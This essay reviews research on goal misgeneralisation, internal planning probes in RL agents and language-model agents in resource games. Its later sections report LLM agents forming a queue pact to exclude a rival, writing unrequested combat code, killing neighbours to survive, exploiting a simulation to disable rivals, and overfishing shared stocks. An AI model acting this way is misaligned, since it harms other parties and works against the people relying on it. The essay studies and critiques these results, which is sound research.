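The key-hoarding agent that Thorstad describes comes from an experiment in Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests and picks up any key it reaches. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio.

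In a hypothetical example, a training maze has five keys and ten chests, so every key is worth collecting, and the agent will pass plenty of chests on the way. In a test maze with ten keys and five chests, the agent needs only five of the keys.

In the test mazes, the trained agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half of the keys were useless. This gained no extra reward and delayed the reward from the chests. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

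Langosco and colleagues give the ratio of keys to chests but not their numbers, and they don't report how many surplus keys the agent collected on average. The agent's average return was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but without those numbers it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from hoarding. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses mazes with either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests, so at least seven keys are useless in the second kind.

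The game has only one agent, so it shows hoarding but not denial. It also tests what the agent pursues more directly than how it chooses its moves. An agent that planned to own as many keys as possible would also collect the surplus. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate an agent that optimises internally. The agent's attempts to reach the displayed keys look more like a response to a familiar cue than a plan, since an agent that predicted the result of moving towards the display would expect to gain nothing. However, a planner with a poor model of the screen could make the same mistake.

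Another of their experiments, in the platform game CoinRun, gives some evidence about the mechanism. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right whether or not the coin was there. The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end. The critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, but the agent ran on through it all 114 times it got there. The policy therefore was not choosing moves by searching for the states with the highest value estimates.

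### Hoarding that partly adjusts

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case, Monster Gridworld, in which an agent earns reward by eating apples and can also pick up shields, which earn no reward. When a monster hits an agent that has a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once there are none.

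The researchers trained one agent on 25-step games and another on 200-step games, then tested both on 200-step games. The agent trained on short games kept collecting shields when it could have collected apples. It partly adjusted to the absence of monsters, collecting somewhat fewer shields and more apples, but it adjusted less than the agent trained on long games. A stored rule can therefore produce a partial adjustment, so a small drop in hoarding would not be enough to show that an agent was planning.

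Training may leave such rules in place because they rarely lower the agent's return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this for returns between 0 and 1. Suppose that pursuing the wrong goal can lower the return in only a share α of the training levels, and that training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no greater than ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere. For example, if one maze in 100 has surplus keys, hoarding them lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

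Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible. In their gridworlds, this was more robust than standard training, but it did not always work. The result matters for hide-and-seek because, once seekers could climb, hiders rarely had a reason to learn when a ramp was harmless.

### Extra time in Sokoban

Better evidence of planning in model-free agents comes from Sokoban, where an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network whose memory has the same grid layout as the board. The best version has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

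Guez and colleagues tested whether the trained agent did better with more time to compute before moving. They made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a puzzle, so the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. This raised the success rate on medium-difficulty puzzles by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

The agent got no new information from the board during those steps, so the improvement had to come from further computation. We would expect this if the network were working out a plan, although a learned heuristic that refines its answer in stages could also benefit.

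Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that in puzzles the agent could solve only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get that time. The agent also sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared, so the agent had apparently learned to give up points for more computing time.

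### How a probe reads a plan

To look for a plan inside the network, Bush and colleagues trained probes. A probe is a small, simple model that predicts something from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. The procedure for finding planned box pushes works as follows:

1. Choose what the plan should contain. For each square of the board, the researchers used the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square (up, down, left or right), or "never".
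2. Run the trained agent on many puzzles and save its activations at every step. Each square has 32 activations in each layer.
3. Label each square by looking at what the agent did later in the game. If it next pushed a box off the square to the left, the label is "left".
4. Train the probe to predict the labels from the activations. It has a list of 32 weights for each of the five labels, 160 in total, and predicts the label with the highest score.
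5. Test the probe on new puzzles, and compare it with a probe trained on the board itself.

If g is the list of activations at a square and w_k is the list of weights for label k, the score is

l_k = w_k · g

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board. The comparison is important because future moves depend on the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out a solution itself. A probe with 160 weights has little capacity to do that, so most of the information must already have been inside the network in a form the probe could easily use.

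The predicted pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked one. When the researchers gave the agent five extra steps to compute, the predictions became more accurate.

### Changing the plan

A successful probe shows that the activations predict later moves, but not that they cause those moves. The activations might be a by-product of whatever controls the agent. Researchers test this by changing the activations and watching what the agent does.

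Bush and colleagues added a label's weights to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + w_k

The new score for that label is w_k · g + |w_k|², where |w_k|² is the sum of the squared weights. The change always raises the score, so it pushes the network towards representing that move.

The researchers tested this on puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the required direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. They used 200 puzzles to redirect the agent's path and another 200 to redirect a box.

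In the network's last layer, the changes to the agent's path worked 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. Changes to the box's route worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random ones. In the first layer, changes to the box's route worked 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random changes.

Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's activations more precisely, on harder, standard puzzles. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps ahead. Changing the activations it used altered the agent's behaviour as intended in 49.3% of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without leading to an obvious dead end.

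The probe for the agent's own movements shows why the second test is necessary. It predicted movements fairly well, with an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) of 72.3%. But changing the activations it used altered the agent's behaviour as intended only 7.1% of the time. Much of the information it detected evidently did not control the agent's behaviour.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later identified 59 parts of the network, called path channels, that store planned moves in a form researchers can read without a probe. When they erased the contents of these channels at each step and let the network recompute them from the current board, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 parts that were not path channels.

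The weights connecting the path channels also encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. An obstacle weakens the route leading to it, and when two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

The researchers disagree with their earlier work about whether this amounts to search. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value, whereas the 2025 study describes competing routes, each with something similar to a value. The network does not appear to calculate a route's length, but it usually selects short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. This fits the definition of planning used here reasonably well, since the network predicts where moves lead and selects between alternatives, but the comparison is cruder than adding up the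 expected rewards.

### An agent rewarded for denying

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 team that received a bonus for denying creeps, has also been the subject of a study of this kind. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small networks to predict later events from its memory. The events included destroying enemy buildings, killing heroes and reaching particular places. They set the target for each prediction by

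yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The target is therefore close to 1 just before the event and smaller further ahead. With their γ of 1 − 1/900, it is about 0.61 one minute before the event, at OpenAI Five's rate of one decision every 0.133 seconds.

Raiman and colleagues report evidence that OpenAI Five plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They trained networks to predict its future actions from its memory. In a game against the world champions, these networks predicted an attack on a tower, then stopped predicting it when an enemy hero came to defend. OpenAI Five may have changed its plan, or the prediction may have followed the defender's visible position. The researchers did not edit the memory and check whether the agents' behaviour changed, nor did they compare their results with predictions from the visible game alone. Their networks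 also had more capacity to work out the answer themselves than Bush and colleagues' linear probes.

The researchers rewarded their agent for denial but did not try to predict denies, so they did not test whether it planned to deny. It is unclear whether anyone has probed a hide-and-seek or Gathering agent for such a plan.

### From Sokoban to hide-and-seek

The Sokoban results show that model-free training can produce planning, but not that it did so in hiders.

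A Sokoban board is fully visible, moves have predictable effects, and there is no opponent. The network's grid-shaped memory also matches the board, which makes it easier to store a route. Hiders see only part of an arena, and what happens to a loose ramp depends on other players. Their memory is not arranged as a grid, and the simpler recurrent network in Guez and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from extra time. That result is only weak evidence against planning in hiders, because the tasks and the rest of the networks differ so much.

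Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network playing Sokoban. They left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Planning is even less likely in the Gathering agents, whose small networks had no memory and whose behaviour Leibo and colleagues described as habit.

### A proposed test for ramp locking

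The following experiment is a proposal. It would take away the seekers' ability to use ramps, signal this to trained hiders, and see whether they still lock them. This would also prevent box surfing, so the hiders would have no reason to lock the ramps. (The hide-and-seek transfer tests cannot answer the question because they trained the agents on new rewards.)

The signal has to mean something to the hiders. A new light would tell neither a planner nor a creature of habit that ramps had become harmless. But if training rewarded hiders for leaving ramps alone under that light, they could learn this as another stored rule. The hiders therefore need to learn what the light means without practising the choice that the test will measure:

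1. Train hiders in the ordinary game under a blue light, against seekers that can climb, until they reliably lock the ramps. Use a short preparation phase, so that a trip to the ramps delays the fort.
2. Mix in games where the hiders start inside a finished fort and cannot reach the ramps. Under a blue light, seekers climb in. Under a red light, they cannot climb, so the hiders stay safe.
3. Stop all training and put the hiders in the ordinary game under a red light, with seekers that cannot climb. Count how often the hiders lock the ramps from the first game onwards.
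4. If they continue, resume training under the red light and measure how quickly the locking fades.

Because the preparation phase is short, locking the ramps loses the hiders points. Suppose a trip to the ramps leaves the hiders in view for 20 scoring steps, a loss of 40 points. In the earlier example, preventing the seekers from climbing in was worth 168 points, so the trip gains 128 points overall under a blue light and loses 40 under a red light. A good planner would make the trip only under a blue light.

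A second group of hiders should go through the same training, except that seekers can climb under both lights in step 2. If this group also stops locking the ramps in the red-light test, the unusual combination of the light and the ordinary game may have disrupted its behaviour. The researchers should also check that the first group still blocks the doorways, since seekers could walk in through them. Hiders that stopped defending themselves altogether might have learned only that they are safe under the red light.

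| Result under the red light | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Locking stops at once, the hiders still block doorways, and the second group keeps locking | The hiders use a prediction about the seekers |
| Locking continues at first, then fades with training | The hiders follow a stored rule, which training corrects |
| Locking falls only slightly at first | The rule responds partly to the light, as with the shields in Monster Gridworld |
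| Locking continues after long training | The hiders rarely try the alternative, or they have a broader tendency to control objects |

The first two results should differ in how soon the behaviour changes. As a rough estimate, if locking were a single habitual choice and each round of training could reduce its probability by at most a fifth, the probability would take at least 14 rounds to fall from 95% to below 5%. Real locking involves many choices, so the habit would probably take longer to fade. A planner should change its behaviour before the first round.

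Even an immediate stop would leave some doubt, because the network might have generalised from the fort games without predicting what a seeker would do with a ramp. To help settle this, researchers could train a probe to predict from the hiders' memory whether a seeker will climb a loose ramp, then change the memory to "will not climb" under a blue light. If the hiders then stopped locking the ramps but still blocked the doorways, and random changes of the same size did not have this effect, that would be strong evidence that a prediction about the seekers was causing the locking.

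## Language-model players in resource games since 2023

Researchers need experiments on a hider's behaviour or memory to find out whether it predicts anything. A language-model player often writes down a reason before it acts, which seems to make the question easier. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous collection of human writing to predict text, then trained further to follow instructions. To make one play a game, researchers describe the rules and the current position in words, ask for a move and report what happened. The network's weights stay the same during the game, so the player can learn only from the text it receives (the prompt).

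Language-model players may also use tactics they didn't learn by playing the game. The hiders in hide-and-seek learned to lock ramps because locking raised their reward over millions of games. A language model has already learned from human accounts of monopolies, alliances and price wars, and its prompt may list such tactics among the permitted moves. When it shuts out a rival, it may be responding to the game's incentives or continuing a pattern from human writing that resembles the game's description.

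### Five services on one server

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses two experiments to separate two ways a group can run short of a shared resource. In over-demand, many players make requests at once that add up to more than the supply. In monopolisation, a few players capture most of the supply, so others cannot finish their work.

In the over-demand experiment, five agents run services that produce images, text, video, code and speech. They share a server with a capacity of 20 teraflops, a unit of computing speed. In each of five rounds, every agent requests between 2 and 8 teraflops, and the quality of its output rises with the amount it receives. If the requests add up to a total S above 20, the server cuts all of them:

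received = requested × (20/S)²

If all five agents request 4, each receives 4. If one of them then requests 8, the total is 24, so that agent receives 5.6 and the others 2.8 each. If all five request 8, each receives 2. An agent that requests 4 while the others request 8 receives 1.2. In any single round, requesting 8 gives an agent the most computing power whatever the others do. The round has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma in Gathering.

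Huang and colleagues gave the agents two goals, high quality and staying within capacity. One version of the prompt put quality first, another put capacity first, and a third didn't rank them. The cuts were larger when quality came first than in the other two versions, but no version eliminated them. The agents received a report on allocations and cuts after every round, yet some still didn't lower their requests, leaving the others to lower theirs.

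Requesting extra computing power wasn't hoarding, because the power improved an agent's current work. It wasn't denial either, because an agent alone on the server would have had the same reason to request it. The scoring encouraged large requests, though the instructions partly discouraged them. The analysis is based on the requests and the cuts, so it doesn't show whether any agent wrote about depriving the others.

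### A pact in the queue

The monopolisation experiment comes much closer to denial. Three agents, A, B and C, queue in that order for one graphics processor. Each has a job with a 6-hour first stage and a 4-hour second stage. The first 20 hours cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150. An agent starts with $180, exactly enough for the first stage at the low price, and earns $500 for completing that stage. The second stage costs $120 at the low price and $600 at the high price, more than any agent can afford.

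An agent that finishes a stage goes to the back of the queue and can use a "guarantee" to move one other agent to the front. If nobody uses one, the three agents complete their first stages in turn, which takes 18 hours, and the remaining two cheap hours are too few for anyone's second stage. If A and C keep promoting each other, they run in the order A, C, A, C, which takes 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20 hours, so both finish and B never starts.

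In four of six trials, A used the guarantee after its first stage, always for C. It never promoted B, explaining that doing so would change nothing because B was already next. C promoted A in four trials and B in two. When the guarantee was free, A and C tended to form a lasting pact and use up the cheap hours. When it cost $80, they stopped cooperating once A had finished, since A had no reason to pay for C's second stage.

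The fee broke up the pact that had shut B out, and Huang and colleagues counted fewer monopolisation failures, but their rules imply that the fee did little for B. B needed six cheap hours to begin, and only four remained after A's two stages and C's first. A failure also counted as monopolisation only if some of the agents had used the entire cheap period, so the count could fall even if B was still shut out.

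The agents' goal was to maximise their own profit. Nobody instructed them to exclude B, but at most two agents could finish, so the scoring strongly implied that someone would lose out. A's written reasons fell into two groups. In some trials, A wrote that it was making an ally and that the two could share the remaining cheap hours, which makes B's exclusion a by-product. In others, it wrote that both choices gave it the same profit but that promoting C "introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me". This second reason describes denial, because the only benefit A named was harm to its rivals.

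### Programs for Gathering and Cleanup

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a language model writes a program, and ten agents each follow a copy of it for 1,000 steps. The model then receives the results and revises the program, up to three times. The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from 2026, with three independent runs per setting.

The prompt always included the instruction to maximise the average reward per agent. In one condition, the model received only that reward and its previous program. In the other, it also received the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, the measures that Perolat and colleagues had used for the Commons Game. The table gives the average total points that the ten agents earned per step.

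| Game and model | Reward only | Reward and group measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.79 | 2.75 |

Attack strategies appeared in Gathering under reward-only feedback. A sample program from that condition divides the map into ten vertical strips, one per agent, and adds combat rules. The agent always fires if a rival directly ahead is one hit from removal, and turns to get such a shot if it can. It chases wounded rivals within eight squares and fires on any rival within two. A sample program written with feedback that included the group measures assigns each square to the agent that can reach it soonest, and never fires. Neither program attempts a monopoly, because every agent gets a territory and may leave it when the apples there run out.

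The attacks could not have helped the model reach its stated goal. Apples in this game return after 25 steps whatever the agents do, so removing one of ten identical agents only reduces the number of apples picked. The prompt did not tell the model to attack or reward it for attacking, but it described the beam and supplied ready-made functions for finding opponents and lining up shots, which made combat an obvious thing to program.

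*Beyond Scalar Rewards* argues that the group measures help the model coordinate the agents. The wording of these measures may also have mattered. The prompt defined peace as the absence of aggressive beaming, with a higher score meaning less aggression, so the model could read in plain language that firing was undesirable. Giving one model the definitions without the scores, and another the scores under neutral names, would show whether the definitions or the scores stopped the shooting.

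It is unclear how common the fighting was or how much it reduced the harvest. The paper includes samples of combat code but does not report how many programs contained it. The map has about 120 apple sites, which can produce at most about 4.8 apples per step once they begin to regrow. Gemini's reward-only programs collected 4.58 per step, so any fighting among those agents must have reduced the group's harvest very little.

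In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clear waste from a river. An agent loses 1 point for clearing waste, but everyone benefits. Agents clear waste with one beam and can fire another at each other. Firing this second beam loses the shooter 1 point, takes 50 from the target and removes the target for 25 steps. In the reward-only sample, only four of the ten agents ever cleaned, so the problem was free riding rather than attack. In the sample with group measures, more agents cleaned as the pollution increased.

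In one test, a researcher prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write programs that exploited the simulation, and it produced five. One of them disabled rivals by making their time-outs endless, which raised the attacker's score in Cleanup from 17 to 103 against simple apple-pickers. The model looked for exploits because it was asked to, but it devised the method itself. The main experiments produced no evidence of such cheating.

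### A building economy played both ways

*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) directly compares trained agents with language-model players, but it offers little evidence about hoarding. It extends the AI Economist and builds a similar economy for language-model players, who describe their actions in words that a "game master" program translates into results. Each version has six players, who can build houses, trade them or trade building skill.

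Dizaji compared governments that gave players' votes different weight in deciding how to spend tax money on materials. Trained agents built the most houses relative to their trading when the government acted on the vote total. When the government aimed for equality, language-model players seemed to build most if it decided for them, but when it aimed for productivity, they seemed to build most if it left the decision to each player.

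The study ran each setting only once, and Dizaji says the findings need further evaluation. It measured building and trading, not unused stocks or obstruction, so it provides no evidence that either kind of player hoarded materials or blocked a rival.

### Overfishing and expulsion

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the nearest language-model equivalent of the Commons Game. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. If less than 5 tons of fish remain, the fishery collapses. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. Two other scenarios, about grazing and pollution, use the same arithmetic.

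If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 grow back to 100 each time, and each agent can catch 120 tons in a year. If each catches 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody catches any more. Overfishing on this scale therefore harms even an agent that cares only about its own total.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, five times in each scenario. With GPT-4o, the best of them, the resource lasted all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). The figure was 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4-turbo. With eight of the weaker models, the resource lasted less than two months on average.

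The prompts were meant to encourage neither greed nor cooperation, but the scoring counted each agent's catch, and *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the agents' individual goals as maximising consumption and surviving. Taking fish was therefore part of the task, but depleting the lake worked against those goals.

Much of the overfishing seems to come from miscalculation. When models chose a catch without a group discussion, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. In another test, the researchers added a sentence stating the most that each agent could catch without shrinking the stock if all of them caught that much. This extended survival by an average of four months and raised each agent's total by 29 units. The sentence may have supplied a missing calculation, but it may also have worked as a moral hint.

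Talking also helped agents fish sustainably. In their conversations, they usually agreed on a catch limit at or below the sustainable level. An agent that had overfished tended to avoid the subject, which is different from writing out a plan to deprive others.

Only one test included an agent explicitly told to be greedy. After three months, a fifth agent joined four GPT-4o agents with orders to maximise its own profit and disregard everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In one example, the newcomer took a large catch at first but reduced it after the others objected, despite its instructions.

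*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a more recent version in which five agents write and vote on their own rules. They can penalise large catches, transfer resources or expel a member. When fish were abundant, self-government raised survival of the intact community by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed all five. No fishing rule could have kept everyone alive then, so the failure partly reflects the scarcity itself. Expelling a member would clearly be exclusion, but the designers supplied that power, as with the hiders' lock.

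### Attacks between starving agents

GovSim agents can exhaust a supply but cannot attack each other. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, let language-model agents attack each other in a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a classic program about agents gathering food. Their agents use energy at every step and die when it runs out. They can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

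In the harshest test, two agents began side by side with 20 units of energy each, in a world with no source of more. Staying still used 1 unit per step and moving used 2, so killing the other agent could only postpone death. In a second version, the researchers added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game.

In a separate test, researchers ordered an agent to fetch a treasure from beyond a poison zone that, according to the prompt, would soon kill it. The last column of the table gives the share of trials in which the agent complied.

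| Model | Attacked, original prompt | Attacked, "game" sentence added | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% |

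Claude 3.5 Haiku did the opposite of GPT-4o, sharing energy in 83.3% of trials with the original prompt and in all trials with the extra sentence. The attack percentages are consistent with six trials per condition. If so, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would occur about 8% of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect.

Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of survival instincts that models absorb from human writing. The poison test is evidence against a single survival instinct, which should have led the models that killed to live longer to avoid the poison too. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half of the trials but crossed the poison every time, while GPT-4o-mini never killed anyone and usually refused to cross.

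In the prompt, the researchers told agents that they could kill others to get their energy, but set no goal or score and neither instructed nor rewarded attacks. They saw similar behaviour in preliminary tests with milder words than "kill". In one logged attack, the agent named the tactic and wrote that taking the other's energy "may be the only way to survive". Killing was mainly a way to take energy, although it also stopped the victim from using the world's resources.

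Something like hoarding appeared in an easier setting, where GPT-4o-mini agents could gather energy and reproduce but not attack or share. Reproducing used 150 units of energy. Most agents reproduced soon after they had enough, but a substantial minority first built up much larger reserves, though they received no reward for doing so. They may have kept the reserves as insurance or just taken longer to choose reproduction, and the energy totals alone don't distinguish the two.

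### How much a written reason explains

The agent that promoted C and the agent that killed its neighbour both wrote reasons that fit their actions. Such reasons deserve some weight because the model writes them before the move, and the move depends on all the text so far. Unlike an excuse written afterwards, a written plan can therefore guide the action.

A language model has learned to write sensible explanations of choices, and it can produce one whether or not it describes what determined the choice. In stories, a starving character who attacks someone often says there was no other way. Masumori and Ikegami's prompt also asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings" at every step, so an agent that reports fear of death may be answering in the expected style.

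Masumori and Ikegami reproduce a full response in which an agent's action was only loosely connected to what it wrote. The agent had 343 units of energy and could see ten energy sources. It wrote that it could focus on gathering resources, then chose to stay where it was. Its notes from the previous three steps described its energy strategy in nearly the same phrases.

The Sokoban experiments, in which researchers edited a network's activations and watched its moves, suggest a better test. Researchers could replace the sentence about survival in an attacker's reasoning with a neutral one and let the model continue. If it attacked just as often, the sentence probably did not cause the attack.

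In the Gathering programs, the code determines every move, so anyone can read exactly when an agent will shoot. An agent programmed to fire at any rival one hit from removal follows a fixed rule without estimating what the removal would gain, even though the same program may search for the shortest path to an apple. But why the model wrote that rule is as hard to establish as the reason for any other move by a language model.

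### Experience and wording

Language-model players needed very little experience of each game. The Gathering agents of 2017 trained for 40 million steps, whereas the model that wrote the combat code had seen only averages from its earlier programs, which had run for at most 15,000 steps. Agent A could promote C the first time it had the chance, and the starving agents had at most about 20 steps to discover attacking.

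As with the pretrained hide-and-seek players, most of the learning took place before the game began, and it may have included Gathering itself. The prompt named Gathering and the class of social dilemmas it belongs to, and researchers have been publishing accounts of agents shooting one another in the game since 2017. The combat code might therefore derive partly from that literature. An unfamiliar game with the same incentives, but new names for the beam and the apples, would be a fairer test of whether a model can work out the tactic for itself.

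The other large difference is that a single sentence in the prompt can change what a language-model player does, whereas the trained agents had no prompt. In the Sugarscape test, adding the "game" sentence cut GPT-4o's attack rate by four-fifths but did not change Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Huang and colleagues found similar unpredictability in a market where three sellers of identical goods could message one another. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none when the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in three when a patient, reward-seeking persona was added. With so few runs, chance could explain much of the difference. Direct warnings to behave fairly were also unreliable, since agents often kept exploiting the rules.

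Language models can also adjust to a rule change at once. The $80 fee ended the pact in the queue without any retraining, whereas the Q-learning agent in the gate example needed many more games to adjust. Under the test proposed for hiders, such a quick change is evidence of planning. The evidence is weaker here because the prompt included the fee, and a model could have learned from human writing not to pay for something useless.

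The model matters as much as the prompt. GPT-4.1 never attacked in the test where the older GPT-4o usually did, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same year as GPT-4.1, attacked half the time. Developers have since replaced the models used in the Sugarscape and original GovSim studies, so those rates describe systems from 2024 and 2025. The 2026 programs for Gathering show that newer models can still produce attacks nobody requested, but because the task is different, they don't show whether the tendency has grown or shrunk.
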